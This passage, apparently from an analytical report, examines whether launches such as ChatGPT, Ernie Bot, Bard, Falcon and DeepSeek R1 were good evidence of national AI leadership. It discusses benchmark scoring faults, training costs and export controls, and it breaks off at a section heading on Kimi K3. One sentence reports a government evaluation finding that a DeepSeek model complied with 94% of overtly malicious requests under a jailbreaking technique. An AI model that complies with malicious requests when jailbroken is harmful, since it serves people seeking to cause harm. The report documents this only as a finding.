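The launch did draw attention to people who later mattered. Tang and his team had created Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, to develop uses for their models, and the company helped present a "virtual student" based on Wu Dao at the June 2021 event. Its line of models goes back to GLM, an 11-billion-parameter language model in the first Wu Dao release of March 2021. GLM-130B followed in August 2022, the chatbot ChatGLM in March 2023, and GLM-4 in January 2024.

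In March 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5 was the top open-weight model on Arena, 49 points behind the best closed model. By the Elo formula, a gap of that size means voters would prefer the closed model's answer about 57% of the time. That result placed Z.ai among the world's best developers, though not at the frontier.

BAAI was early in backing the mixture of experts, a design that the industry later adopted, although Google had used it before. *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls its modern form the standard design for large language models. Jidong Zhai, who had worked on FastMoE, also worked on the paper's new system, which trained a model of 1.04 trillion parameters on 12,288 graphics processors.

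Total size is still a poor guide to how much computation such a model does. Zhai and colleagues list Moonshot's Kimi K2 at 1.04 trillion parameters and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 at 355 billion, but each uses about 32 billion for each word. The same caution applies to Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters.

The parameter record was some evidence about the team that built Wu Dao 2.0 because, as one commenter in the forum thread observed, training a model of that size requires money and skilled engineers. It was much weaker evidence about whether China led in AI, and Zhipu's later success did not settle that question either. In January 2026 the company, under its corporate name Knowledge Atlas, joined Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot on a panel about whether China could catch up. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) reported that speakers put the chance of China taking the lead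 at no more than 20%.

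## ChatGPT, Ernie Bot and Falcon, 2022 and 2023

Outsiders could never measure how well Wu Dao 2.0 performed. The showcases of the next two years varied widely in how far outsiders could test them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and let people in most countries type whatever they liked into it. Baidu introduced its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with recorded clips in March 2023. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the applied research arm of a government council in Abu Dhabi, let anyone download its Falcon models, and outsiders soon found a fault in the ranking that Falcon had topped.

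### ChatGPT and the American lead

The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million monthly users in December 2022 and 100 million in January 2023, Gizmodo reported. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million. Inquirer Business' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) says UBS used data from the analytics firm Similarweb, which put the January average at about 13 million visitors a day.

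The true number may have been much lower. Two people who had seen the figures told The New York Times that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months and about five million visits a day. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) trusted this number more because Similarweb estimates traffic partly from browser extensions. Either figure would mean very fast growth for a product that, according to the Times, OpenAI released mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies.

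ChatGPT's launch tested general ability better than a game or a benchmark that the developer had picked, because users chose the tasks. But it was a poor comparison between countries, because no Chinese company had a similar product that people could try on the same questions.

Commentators compared the countries anyway. Writing from Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, Gordon (2023) described a contest between the United States and China in *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. ‘arms race’*. In February, Yuan (2023) argued in *Why China Didn’t Invent ChatGPT* that China had once been about to challenge American dominance but was now far behind. The Straits Times reprint, *Why China didn't invent ChatGPT* (2023), listed earlier reasons for confidence in China, including its plentiful data, its scientists and its lead in AI patent filings. By August, Fortune (2023) wrote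 that China had seemed to have an early lead until ChatGPT "upended the A.I. pecking order".

Neither the United States nor China gained or lost many researchers or data centres between November 2022 and February 2023. Commentators changed their minds because they had seen a new kind of product, and because patents and population had been weak evidence about language models. The American chip controls of October 2022 probably changed China's prospects more than anything that happened in those three months.

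The absence of a Chinese chatbot was also weaker evidence that China was far behind than it seemed. Matsakis (2023), a February newsletter about why China had no rival to ChatGPT, noted that the chatbot was a sensation in China even though OpenAI blocked people there from signing up. Google had not released a rival by the end of January either, although it had a conversational model called LaMDA, so the same reasoning would have implied that Google was far behind too.

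Still, the claim of an American lead was accurate for frontier models and compute. A year after the launch, the South China Morning Post reported that American companies still led the field. The newspaper belongs to Alibaba, which was selling a competing model, so it had little reason to flatter them. Chinese developers did not match GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index until May 2024, and their computing runs were much smaller. "Far behind" was a fair description in 2023, but by the end of 2024 the lag was about six months, and the World Economic Forum (2025) noted that DeepSeek-V3 was beating some well-known American models on common benchmarks.

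ChatGPT's popularity was a weaker indicator of deployment. The UBS estimate did not show where users lived, and the United States later ranked only 24th in the share of people using AI.

### Ernie Bot's recorded launch

Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, presented Ernie Bot in Beijing on 16 March 2023. According to Semafor, he played a video of the chatbot working through a logic puzzle, discussing the Chinese novel *The Three-Body Problem* and producing advertising material. Taylor (2023) reported in *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut* that Li said Ernie Bot was close to ChatGPT and even to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. Li also admitted it was "not perfect yet" and said Baidu was launching it because the market demanded it.

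A recorded clip is weak evidence because the presenter can choose the question and keep the best of many answers. Suppose that a chatbot solves a certain kind of puzzle 30% of the time. The chance of getting at least one good answer in ten attempts is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

Viewers of a recorded clip cannot tell a chatbot that is always right from one whose wrong answers were left out. Nobody showed that Baidu had selected Ernie Bot's answers this way, but viewers could not rule it out. Yu Yingbo, a fund manager in Shenzhen, complained that "it's all just PowerPoints".

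Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by as much as 10% on the day it unveiled Ernie Bot and closed 6.4% lower, which cut about $3 billion from the company's value. They had jumped almost 15% in February after news of the planned chatbot, so the fall reflected disappointed expectations as much as the quality of the product. Investors were also valuing only Baidu, and a company can lose value because it is behind its domestic rivals.

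There were few independent checks in 2023. Reuters' *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie*, published eleven days after the launch, described a version that people could use only with an invitation code. Reuters' testers found that its Chinese was good, but that it made factual errors and avoided political questions. These findings suggested that the chatbot worked, which the clips had not established, but they did not show whether it came close to ChatGPT, let alone GPT-4. Baidu's shares fell again that morning, by up to 4.5%, after the company moved its next presentation behind closed doors.

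By November 2023 Baidu was selling access to a newer version, Ernie Bot 4.0, for 59.9 yuan (about $8) a month. The chatbot quickly gained users and then faced strong competition, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2025 Baidu said it would make Ernie Bot free. That same week Alibaba's chairman confirmed that Apple would work with Alibaba on AI for iPhones in China, after a report that Baidu was struggling to meet Apple's standards.

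Li's claim to be near GPT-4 was wrong. Even the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index at the end of 2023, from 01.AI, was well short of GPT-4. Investors who concluded in March 2023 that Baidu would struggle were closer to right. But the launch did not show that China as a whole would struggle, because other Chinese companies overtook Baidu and narrowed the gap with the United States. Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, overrated Baidu when he told Reuters that it was still the best "national champion" for investors in Chinese AI. Two years later, the strongest competition in China came from companies that had not held a launch event comparable to Baidu's in March 2023.

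### Bard's wrong answer

Google had already had a worse reception. On 6 February 2023 it advertised its new chatbot, Bard, with a short animation in which Bard was asked for discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope that would interest a nine-year-old (Olson, 2023, *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*). One of Bard's answers was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had done that in 2004. Bard may have confused the first picture of such a planet with the first one taken by the Webb telescope.

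Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell from $107.64 to $99.37 on 8 February 2023, a loss of 7.7% and more than $100 billion, according to IOL's *Google's parent company loses more than $100 billion* (2023). Reports of a 9% fall used the lowest price of the day. Bove's *A robot's $100 billion error* (2023) blamed the chatbot's mistake, but that was probably not the only cause. Microsoft had just announced that it would build ChatGPT into its search engine, Bing, and Microsoft's shares rose 3%, as The Conversation noted. Investors therefore had another reason to worry about Google's search business.

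After the episode, some commentators doubted Google's future in AI. The Conversation reported that many people were asking whether this was Google's "Kodak moment", a reference to the camera company that digital photography ruined, though it said the comparison might go too far. Space.com's *James Webb Telescope question costs Google $100 billion* reported that industry observers feared for Google's credibility.

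One wrong answer was very weak support for these fears. Every chatbot of the period made factual errors, including Ernie Bot, and one answer cannot show how often Bard made them. Outsiders could not measure the rate either, because Google was still preparing to open Bard to "trusted testers", according to Information Age. The error did show a lapse in Google's marketing, since the company had not checked its own advertisement.

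Google's models were near the front within the year. In November 2023, TII's researchers, who were competing with Google, named its PaLM-2 Large as one of the world's three best language models and listed PaLM-2 as the model behind Bard. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on the ECI at the end of March 2025, according to Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, and OpenAI took it back 16 days later. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first of 147 models at its release in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*. Artificial Analysis also ranked it first on its own index, three points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and said that Google had the leading language model for the first time (*Gemini 3 Pro*, 2025).

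The two indexes disagree about whether Google had led before, and its leads did not last. Google's next model ranked second at its release in February 2026, behind an OpenAI model from December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. By late 2026, Gemini 3 Pro ranked 59th of 248. But Google kept returning to the top of the index, so it was clearly not on the way out in February 2023.

Bard and Ernie Bot both had bad launches that cost their owners billions. Google then reached the frontier while Baidu lost ground at home, and an observer could not have predicted this difference from the launches. Better clues were available at the time, especially Google's own AI chips and DeepMind's researchers, whereas Baidu could buy American chips only within the limits of the export controls.

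### Falcon and the leaderboard dispute

In May 2023 Falcon-40B, a model with 40 billion parameters, took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, produced this ranking by testing models with four public benchmarks on its own computers. In *Technology Innovation Institute trains the state-of-the-art Falcon LLM 40B foundation model*, TII's project leader, Almazrouei, said that releasing the world's top-ranked open-source model showed "technology leadership" and linked the release to the UAE's national AI strategy. She also said that Falcon-40B had beaten LLaMA-65B, a larger model from the American company Meta.

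However, LLaMA's leaderboard score was much lower than the one Meta had published. According to Analytics India Magazine, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy questioned the result, and another researcher, Yao Fu, reran one of the four benchmarks, MMLU, and found LLaMA ahead. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explained the discrepancy. A language model gives a probability for every token that might come next, and the testing software has to turn those probabilities into a choice between A, B, C and D. Hugging Face compared three programs that did this differently:

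- The original program, from MMLU's creators, compares the probabilities of the four letters and takes the highest.
- HELM, from Stanford University, takes the token that the model would write next. If that is anything other than the correct letter, the answer is wrong.
- The version of the EleutherAI harness that the leaderboard used compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each made up of a letter and its text.

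The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers tend to score lower. Suppose a model gives the correct letter, C, a probability of 0.6 and the wrong letter, A, 0.3. The text of answer C has four tokens and the text of A has two, each with a probability of 0.5. The original program chooses C. A program that multiplies everything together compares

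0.6 × 0.5⁴ = 0.0375 for C with 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.075 for A

and chooses A. Testers can correct for length, but they do not all do so, or do so in the same way.

Hugging Face ran the three programs on the same models. The table gives the percentage of MMLU questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Leaderboard's program | Original program | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | 52.7 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
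| LLaMA-65B | 48.8 | 63.6 | 63.7 |
| LLaMA-30B | 45.7 | 58.4 | 58.3 |

Falcon-40B scored about four points higher than LLaMA-65B on the leaderboard's evaluation program but about eight points lower on the original one. Even the smaller LLaMA-30B beat Falcon-40B on both alternative programs. LLaMA-65B's shortfall of almost 15 points on one benchmark lowered its average over the four benchmarks by nearly four points.

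A commenter on the leaderboard's Hugging Face forum traced part of the problem to a fault in how the harness split text into tokens, which lowered the scores of all the LLaMA models. Hugging Face switched to a corrected version of the harness and, according to a later notice on its forum, updated every model's score. A member of the Falcon team had helped Hugging Face investigate, and nothing suggests that TII caused the fault or knew of it when it celebrated.

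TII's own paper, *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023), later put Falcon-40B behind a smaller Meta model too. Falcon-40B scored 57.0 on MMLU, against 62.6 for Meta's newer LLaMA-2 34B, which had used nearly 70% more computation. The paper also showed that the wording of a test can greatly affect scores. On OpenBookQA, another multiple-choice benchmark, listing the possible answers in the question raised the score of TII's largest model, Falcon-180B, from 47.6 to 76.4 but cut the smallest model's score from 44.6 to 24.4. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a separate ranking with standard questions, partly because published MMLU scores remained hard to compare.

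In 2024 Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard. It explained in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that the old benchmarks had become too easy and that some newer models showed signs of having trained on the questions. On the harder benchmarks, some models moved by up to 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came first with 43.0 points out of 100, and Meta's Llama 3 70B came second with 36.7.

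The dispute took only weeks to surface because the models were public. Outsiders could correct the claim about Falcon by running the models again.

### Falcon-180B and its rented chips

TII released a much larger model, Falcon-180B, in September 2023. Middle East AI News' *TII announces Falcon 180B LLM* said the model proved that Abu Dhabi could produce world-leading results. Almazrouei and colleagues ranked it among the world's top three models, alongside GPT-4 and PaLM-2 Large.

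Falcon-180B matched 99.5% of PaLM-2 Large's average score on a set of language tasks, but it trailed GPT-4 on all four benchmarks on which the two were compared. On MMLU, Falcon-180B scored 70.6 and GPT-4 scored 86.5, while GPT-3.5, from the family of models behind the original ChatGPT, scored 70.0. On knowledge questions, the UAE's best model was therefore roughly level with what OpenAI had offered the public ten months earlier. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, used Falcon-180B as an example in Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*, where he criticised companies that call a model "unequivocally good" after narrowly taking first place.

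Falcon's hardware was American. TII trained Falcon-40B on up to 384 Nvidia A100 processors and Falcon-180B on up to 4,096, all rented through Amazon's cloud service. Almazrouei did not give the location of the servers. The larger run took about seven million processor hours, which is around ten weeks on the full set. TII put its computation at 43,500 petaflop-days, where one petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for 24 hours:

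43,500 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Falcon 180B's training compute was between a fifth and a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and slightly more than DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3 15 months later. The United Arab Emirates, with about 3,000 AI specialists, could therefore pay for a training run that, for a few months, was as large as China's largest. It could not buy the later improvements in method that let DeepSeek train a much stronger model with slightly less compute.

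On Agarwal and Jain's scale, Falcon belongs in the middle tier because a domestic organisation trained it from scratch on a foreign cloud. The claim that it showed Emirati leadership in AI *did not track*, because its leaderboard lead was partly due to a scoring fault and the compute was available to anyone with the money and Washington's approval. The narrower claim that Abu Dhabi had become a serious developer of open models held up better.

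### The UAE after Falcon

Emirati models in the following years had different aims. TII's Falcon-H1 series ranged from 0.5 to 34 billion parameters, according to HKU SPACE's *TII Falcon-H1 models now available on Amazon Bedrock Marketplace*, and TII mainly promoted its small models as matching larger ones. In October 2026 it released a seven-billion-parameter model for the Emirati dialect of Arabic, as Al-Ittihad's *الابتكار التكنولوجي" يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026) reported. A month earlier another Abu Dhabi institute, IFM, had released six models called K2 Horizon. The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) noted that IFM also published the training data and code, which few developers do. Combs's *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* (2026) described them as the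 largest fully open models in the world.

These are useful, especially to researchers and Arabic speakers. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not compete for the "largest fully open" record, and no Emirati model had led the ECI by August 2026. The UAE has done better in deployment, with 54% of people using AI. Little of that is due to Falcon, since many Emiratis presumably use American chatbots.

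The UAE's biggest change after Falcon was in compute. Cabral (2024), in *UAE-made AI models helping put Middle East on global tech map*, reported an Amazon executive's view that Falcon was drawing attention to the region's potential. Amazon had rented processors to TII, so the executive had an interest in saying this. Construction followed a year later. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled the first phase of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned power capacity of five gigawatts, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Emirati company G42 leads the project with American partners. TII itself kept renting processors. Amazon still described the Falcon models that month as trained on its infrastructure, and Google Cloud lists TII as a customer for its processors.

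The first gigawatt, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, was due to begin in 2026 with 200 megawatts, 4% of the campus's planned total. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that G42's data centre company had finished the two buildings for those 200 megawatts and was starting to test the equipment.

War has made the rest less certain. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on six unnamed sources, said planners now expected to spread the later phases across the country and were considering underground sites and air defences. G42 said work was going ahead as planned.

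The UAE got access to the chips by agreeing to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres. It will soon have far more compute within its borders than when it trained Falcon, but the processors will still be American, as will most of the companies that run the campus with G42.

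## DeepSeek R1, January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released an open-weight model called R1. It scored about as well as o1, OpenAI's best public model, on several tests of mathematics and programming. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day, as many investors briefly concluded that leading AI models no longer needed anything like the thousands of American processors the UAE had rented to build Falcon-180B.

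Commentators conflated three claims that need to be judged separately: that China had caught up, that compute no longer mattered, and that a frontier model cost less than $6 million.

### How DeepSeek built R1

A *reasoning model* writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, which lets it find and correct its mistakes. OpenAI released the first well-known ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and the full o1 in December. OpenAI did not publish its training method, but DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

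DeepSeek started from V3, the general-purpose model it had released in December 2024, and trained it by trial and error on questions whose answers a program could check. The model produced 16 answers to each question, and the program gave each one a reward *r*, mainly for being correct. DeepSeek then scored every answer against the group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

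Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

This first version, R1-Zero, was trained without human examples of reasoning. Its answers still grew longer during training, and it began to recheck its work. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. DeepSeek made R1 by adding cleaned-up examples and further rounds of training.

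The team was Chinese and the chips were American. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, which the company could legally sell to China until October 2023.

### The market reaction

On 26 January the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and DeepSeek's free app rose to the top of the App Store (Fortune, 2025). The next day Nvidia's shares fell 17%, the largest one-day loss of value for any American company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Kahn (2025) attributed the sell-off to the belief that DeepSeek's models rivalled the best American ones at a fraction of the training cost, which threatened demand for Nvidia's processors. President Trump called the app a "wake-up call" for American industry but welcomed cheaper methods, according to Nolan's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025). DW's *DeepSeek's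 popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025) reported that DeepSeek appeared to have overturned the belief that AI required many billions of dollars.

Little of this information was new on 27 January. DeepSeek had published its cost figure a month earlier, with V3, and R1 had been available for a week. Many more people heard of it over the weekend, so the fall in Nvidia's shares reflected that attention more than any discovery made that day.

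### How close R1 came to o1

*DeepSeek-R1* compares the two models on ten benchmarks. The figures are percentages, except for Codeforces, a programming contest site that gives ratings like those in chess.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | contest mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | mathematics | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
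| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| DROP | reading | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| Codeforces | programming contests | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot | editing code | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | obscure facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 and o1 each scored higher on five benchmarks, but R1's largest lead was 2.5 points, while o1 led by 17 on obscure facts and by eight on editing code. The narrow wins mean little because the two companies may have tested under different conditions. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, since it was hard to get access to o1 from mainland China. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared word sequences with the test questions, but it acknowledged that reworded copies of questions from pre-2024 benchmarks could have remained.

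Epoch AI's index, which allows a broader comparison, gives R1 a score of 139.7 in the September 2026 data (139.3 in an earlier edition). OpenAI's o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024, scores 136.6, and o1, released on 17 December, scores 142.7. American models therefore passed R1's level between those dates, which puts R1 one to four months behind. If the frontier had risen in a straight line between the two releases, it would have reached R1's score at the end of October, a little under three months before R1 came out. Epoch AI's method counts from the most recent leading model that scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. For R1 that model was o1-mini, so the method gives a lag of four months.

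The day before R1's release, the same method put China seven months behind. R1 cut the lag to just over four months, close to the shortest in Epoch AI's record. But R1 was probably a little weaker even than o1, which OpenAI had already released. R1's 90% interval on the index ends at 140.8, and o1's begins at 140.9.

DeepSeek could not keep that position. The table applies the same method, including the one-point margin, to seven of its releases.

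| DeepSeek model | Release | ECI | American model it matched | Lag at release, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.2 |
| R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini | 4.3 |
| R1, updated | May 2025 | 142.0 | o1 | 5.3 |
| V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 145.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.0 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 7.5 |
| V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5 | 8.5 |
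| V4 Pro, updated | August 2026 | 155.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 8.0 |

Any one of these lags could be off by a month or two, but together they show that DeepSeek's distance from the frontier roughly doubled after R1. By August 2026 Moonshot and Alibaba also had models that scored higher than DeepSeek's, although the differences among the three companies were within the margin of error.

The claim that China had caught up *did not track*. A Chinese model came within a few months of the best American one in January 2025, but China was about eight months behind at the end of that year and about six months behind in August 2026. The weaker claim that China had become a close follower was right at both dates.

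### What the $5.6 million covered

The famous figure belongs to V3, not R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that training V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800 processors and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million.

About 96% of those hours went on the main training run, which used 2,048 processors for less than two months. According to the report, the total excludes earlier research and DeepSeek's experiments with designs and data. It covers only processor time, so it also leaves out salaries, data collection and the cost of buying the machines. Within weeks people were citing the figure as R1's cost. *DeepSeek* (Sinofsky and Casado, 2025), written for Andreessen's investment firm, listed "an alleged $5.6m cost" among R1's striking features.

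In a later version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek put the additional cost of training R1 at $294,000, again assuming $2 per GPU-hour. Adding V3's cost gives $5.87 million, so "under $6 million" was correct for the final training runs. But that figure left out DeepSeek's earlier trial runs with a smaller model on other processors.

Some people doubted that DeepSeek had used so few processor hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked the number with standard formulas that predict training cost from a model's size, and got about 2.5 million hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million was lower than DeepSeek's figure because it assumed cheaper computing. The paper concluded that DeepSeek's training followed the usual relationship between size and cost. Much of the saving came from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion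 of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token.

DeepSeek's final training run is best compared with another company's final run. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on H100s, which are better processors than H800s, and performed no better than V3, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is eleven times as many hours as V3 took, so DeepSeek's efficiency was impressive. The popular comparison was between the cost of one run and the many billions that American companies were investing in data centres, staff, experiments and services for hundreds of millions of users.

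The cost claim *partly tracked*. It was accurate for the final training run, but it understated what a newcomer would have to spend to join the frontier, because a company has to pay for the research and the machines before it can make a cheap final run.

### Why R1 was weak evidence about compute

There was a reasonable argument that compute had become less important. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations, and that training Grok 3, which xAI announced a month later, took almost 90 times as many. Yet Grok 3 scores 139.1 on the index, slightly below R1. The comparison favors R1, because the version of Grok 3 that Epoch AI tested did not reason at length before answering. Still, it shows that a good method can temporarily make up for a very large difference in compute.

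However, DeepSeek did not reach the same conclusion as investors. *DeepSeek-R1* lists ample computing power as one of three requirements for this kind of training, along with hard questions and a reliable way to check answers. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that money was not the obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes. Reasoning models also need more computing power for each answer, since they write hundreds or thousands of extra tokens. Alice Han noted in Engelsberg Ideas' *China’s AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* that DeepSeek's servers went down under the demand for its chatbot. She also expected cheaper AI to increase the use of chips, as more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal in the nineteenth century.

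Later events fit her view, not the claim that compute no longer mattered. American companies applied the new method with much larger resources, and OpenAI's o3 was more than seven points ahead of R1 by mid-April 2025.

R1 also started an argument about export controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the rules might be speeding up China's progress by forcing engineers to use chips more efficiently. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* made the weaker claim that controls cannot completely stop progress, which R1 supports. The stronger claim is hard to test with R1 because DeepSeek trained on chips that the first version of the rules allowed. R1 therefore shows little about the effect of the tighter October 2023 rules. A chip shortage could explain DeepSeek's growing lag afterwards, but Moonshot and Alibaba did better under the same rules.

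### Why R1 was good evidence about talent

DeepSeek matched much of o1's performance within five months of OpenAI's first reasoning models, without a published method to follow. Junxiao Song, a DeepSeek researcher, had proposed the group-scoring method. The standard alternative trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer is going. Song's method saves memory and computing time by omitting that network.

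These skills were mostly home-grown. Han wrote that Liang had built his models using only local talent. The R1 paper lists none of its 18 core contributors, and only five of the others, as having left the team. The Beijing team behind ResNet, by contrast, worked for an American company, and all its members left the company within four years.

Two things weaken the evidence. OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked, so DeepSeek did not risk pursuing a dead end. DeepSeek also acknowledged that the web pages it used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may have learned from them indirectly, though DeepSeek said this was not deliberate.

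One team's success cannot establish a whole country's strength, but other Chinese teams soon followed. Alibaba's Qwen3 equalled R1's score on Epoch AI's index at the end of April 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 passed it in July. People who took R1 as a sign that China had engineers able to work near the frontier were right.

### CAISI's tests and its interests

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing R1, its May update and DeepSeek V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model tested, on almost every benchmark, and the gap was widest in cybersecurity and software engineering. In November CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and published its scores beside the earlier ones. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on four of the eight benchmarks.

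| Model | Release | Cybench (cyber) | SWE-bench Verified (software) | GPQA (science) | OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 16.7 | 25.4 | 72.6 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 46.9 | 66.7 | 78.8 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 86.9 | 91.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 40.0 | 54.8 | 79.3 | 77.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 40.0 | 56.2 | 83.8 | 84.3 |

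Chinese models improved greatly in ten months. V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking beat Opus 4 in science and mathematics but remained behind it on tasks that require using tools over many steps. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1.

CAISI is not a neutral evaluator. It belongs to the Commerce Department, its mandate came from Trump's AI Action Plan, and it describes itself as part of the effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the September results to claim that "American AI dominates", but the science and mathematics scores do not support that claim.

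Some of the choices in the evaluation also deserve criticism. CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance, but this doesn't show that American models were cheaper in general. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did, but it reported no matching test for American government positions. DeepSeek had released a stronger model, V3.2-Exp, one day before the evaluation appeared.

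CAISI's tests support DeepSeek's capability scores for R1. DeepSeek reported 71.5 on GPQA and 84.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while CAISI measured 72.6 and 87.5. Because its scores were higher than DeepSeek's own, CAISI was probably not trying to make the model look weak.

The large disagreement was over software repair, where DeepSeek reported a score of 49.2 and CAISI reported 25.4. DeepSeek used a fixed sequence of steps, whereas CAISI had the model work as an agent, choosing its own actions within a token limit. DeepSeek had already written that R1 could not use tools and had received little training in software engineering, so a low score under CAISI's conditions is unsurprising. Both scores may be right, but CAISI's is more relevant to anyone who wants a model to repair software unsupervised.

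Epoch AI, which does not have CAISI's mandate, also found that DeepSeek was behind. Its index put V3.2-Exp five points below GPT-5, a lag of about six months. CAISI later published a result in DeepSeek's favour, finding that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on most benchmarks. CAISI's measurements are therefore better evidence than the press statements that accompanied them.

CAISI found that the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. This is a good reason for a company to be careful with DeepSeek's models, but it does not show how far behind China was in capability.

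### The rise of Chinese open-weight models

R1 had its most lasting effect on deployment abroad. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, and credited R1 with driving the adoption of Chinese models generally. DeepSeek made adoption easy by releasing R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify the model, and by adding six smaller versions that needed far less hardware. It built four of those on Alibaba's Qwen models and two on Meta's Llama, so some of the Chinese models that people downloaded had an American base.

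Model quality alone did not determine downloads. Kimi K2 Thinking was much stronger than R1, but it had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month, according to CAISI. It had less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Gpt-oss therefore had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1. An American company could still attract more developers when it gave a model away. Download counts are a rough measure of use, because one person may download a model many times and another may serve thousands of customers from a single copy.

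## Kimi K3 and the perfect Olympiad scores, July 2026

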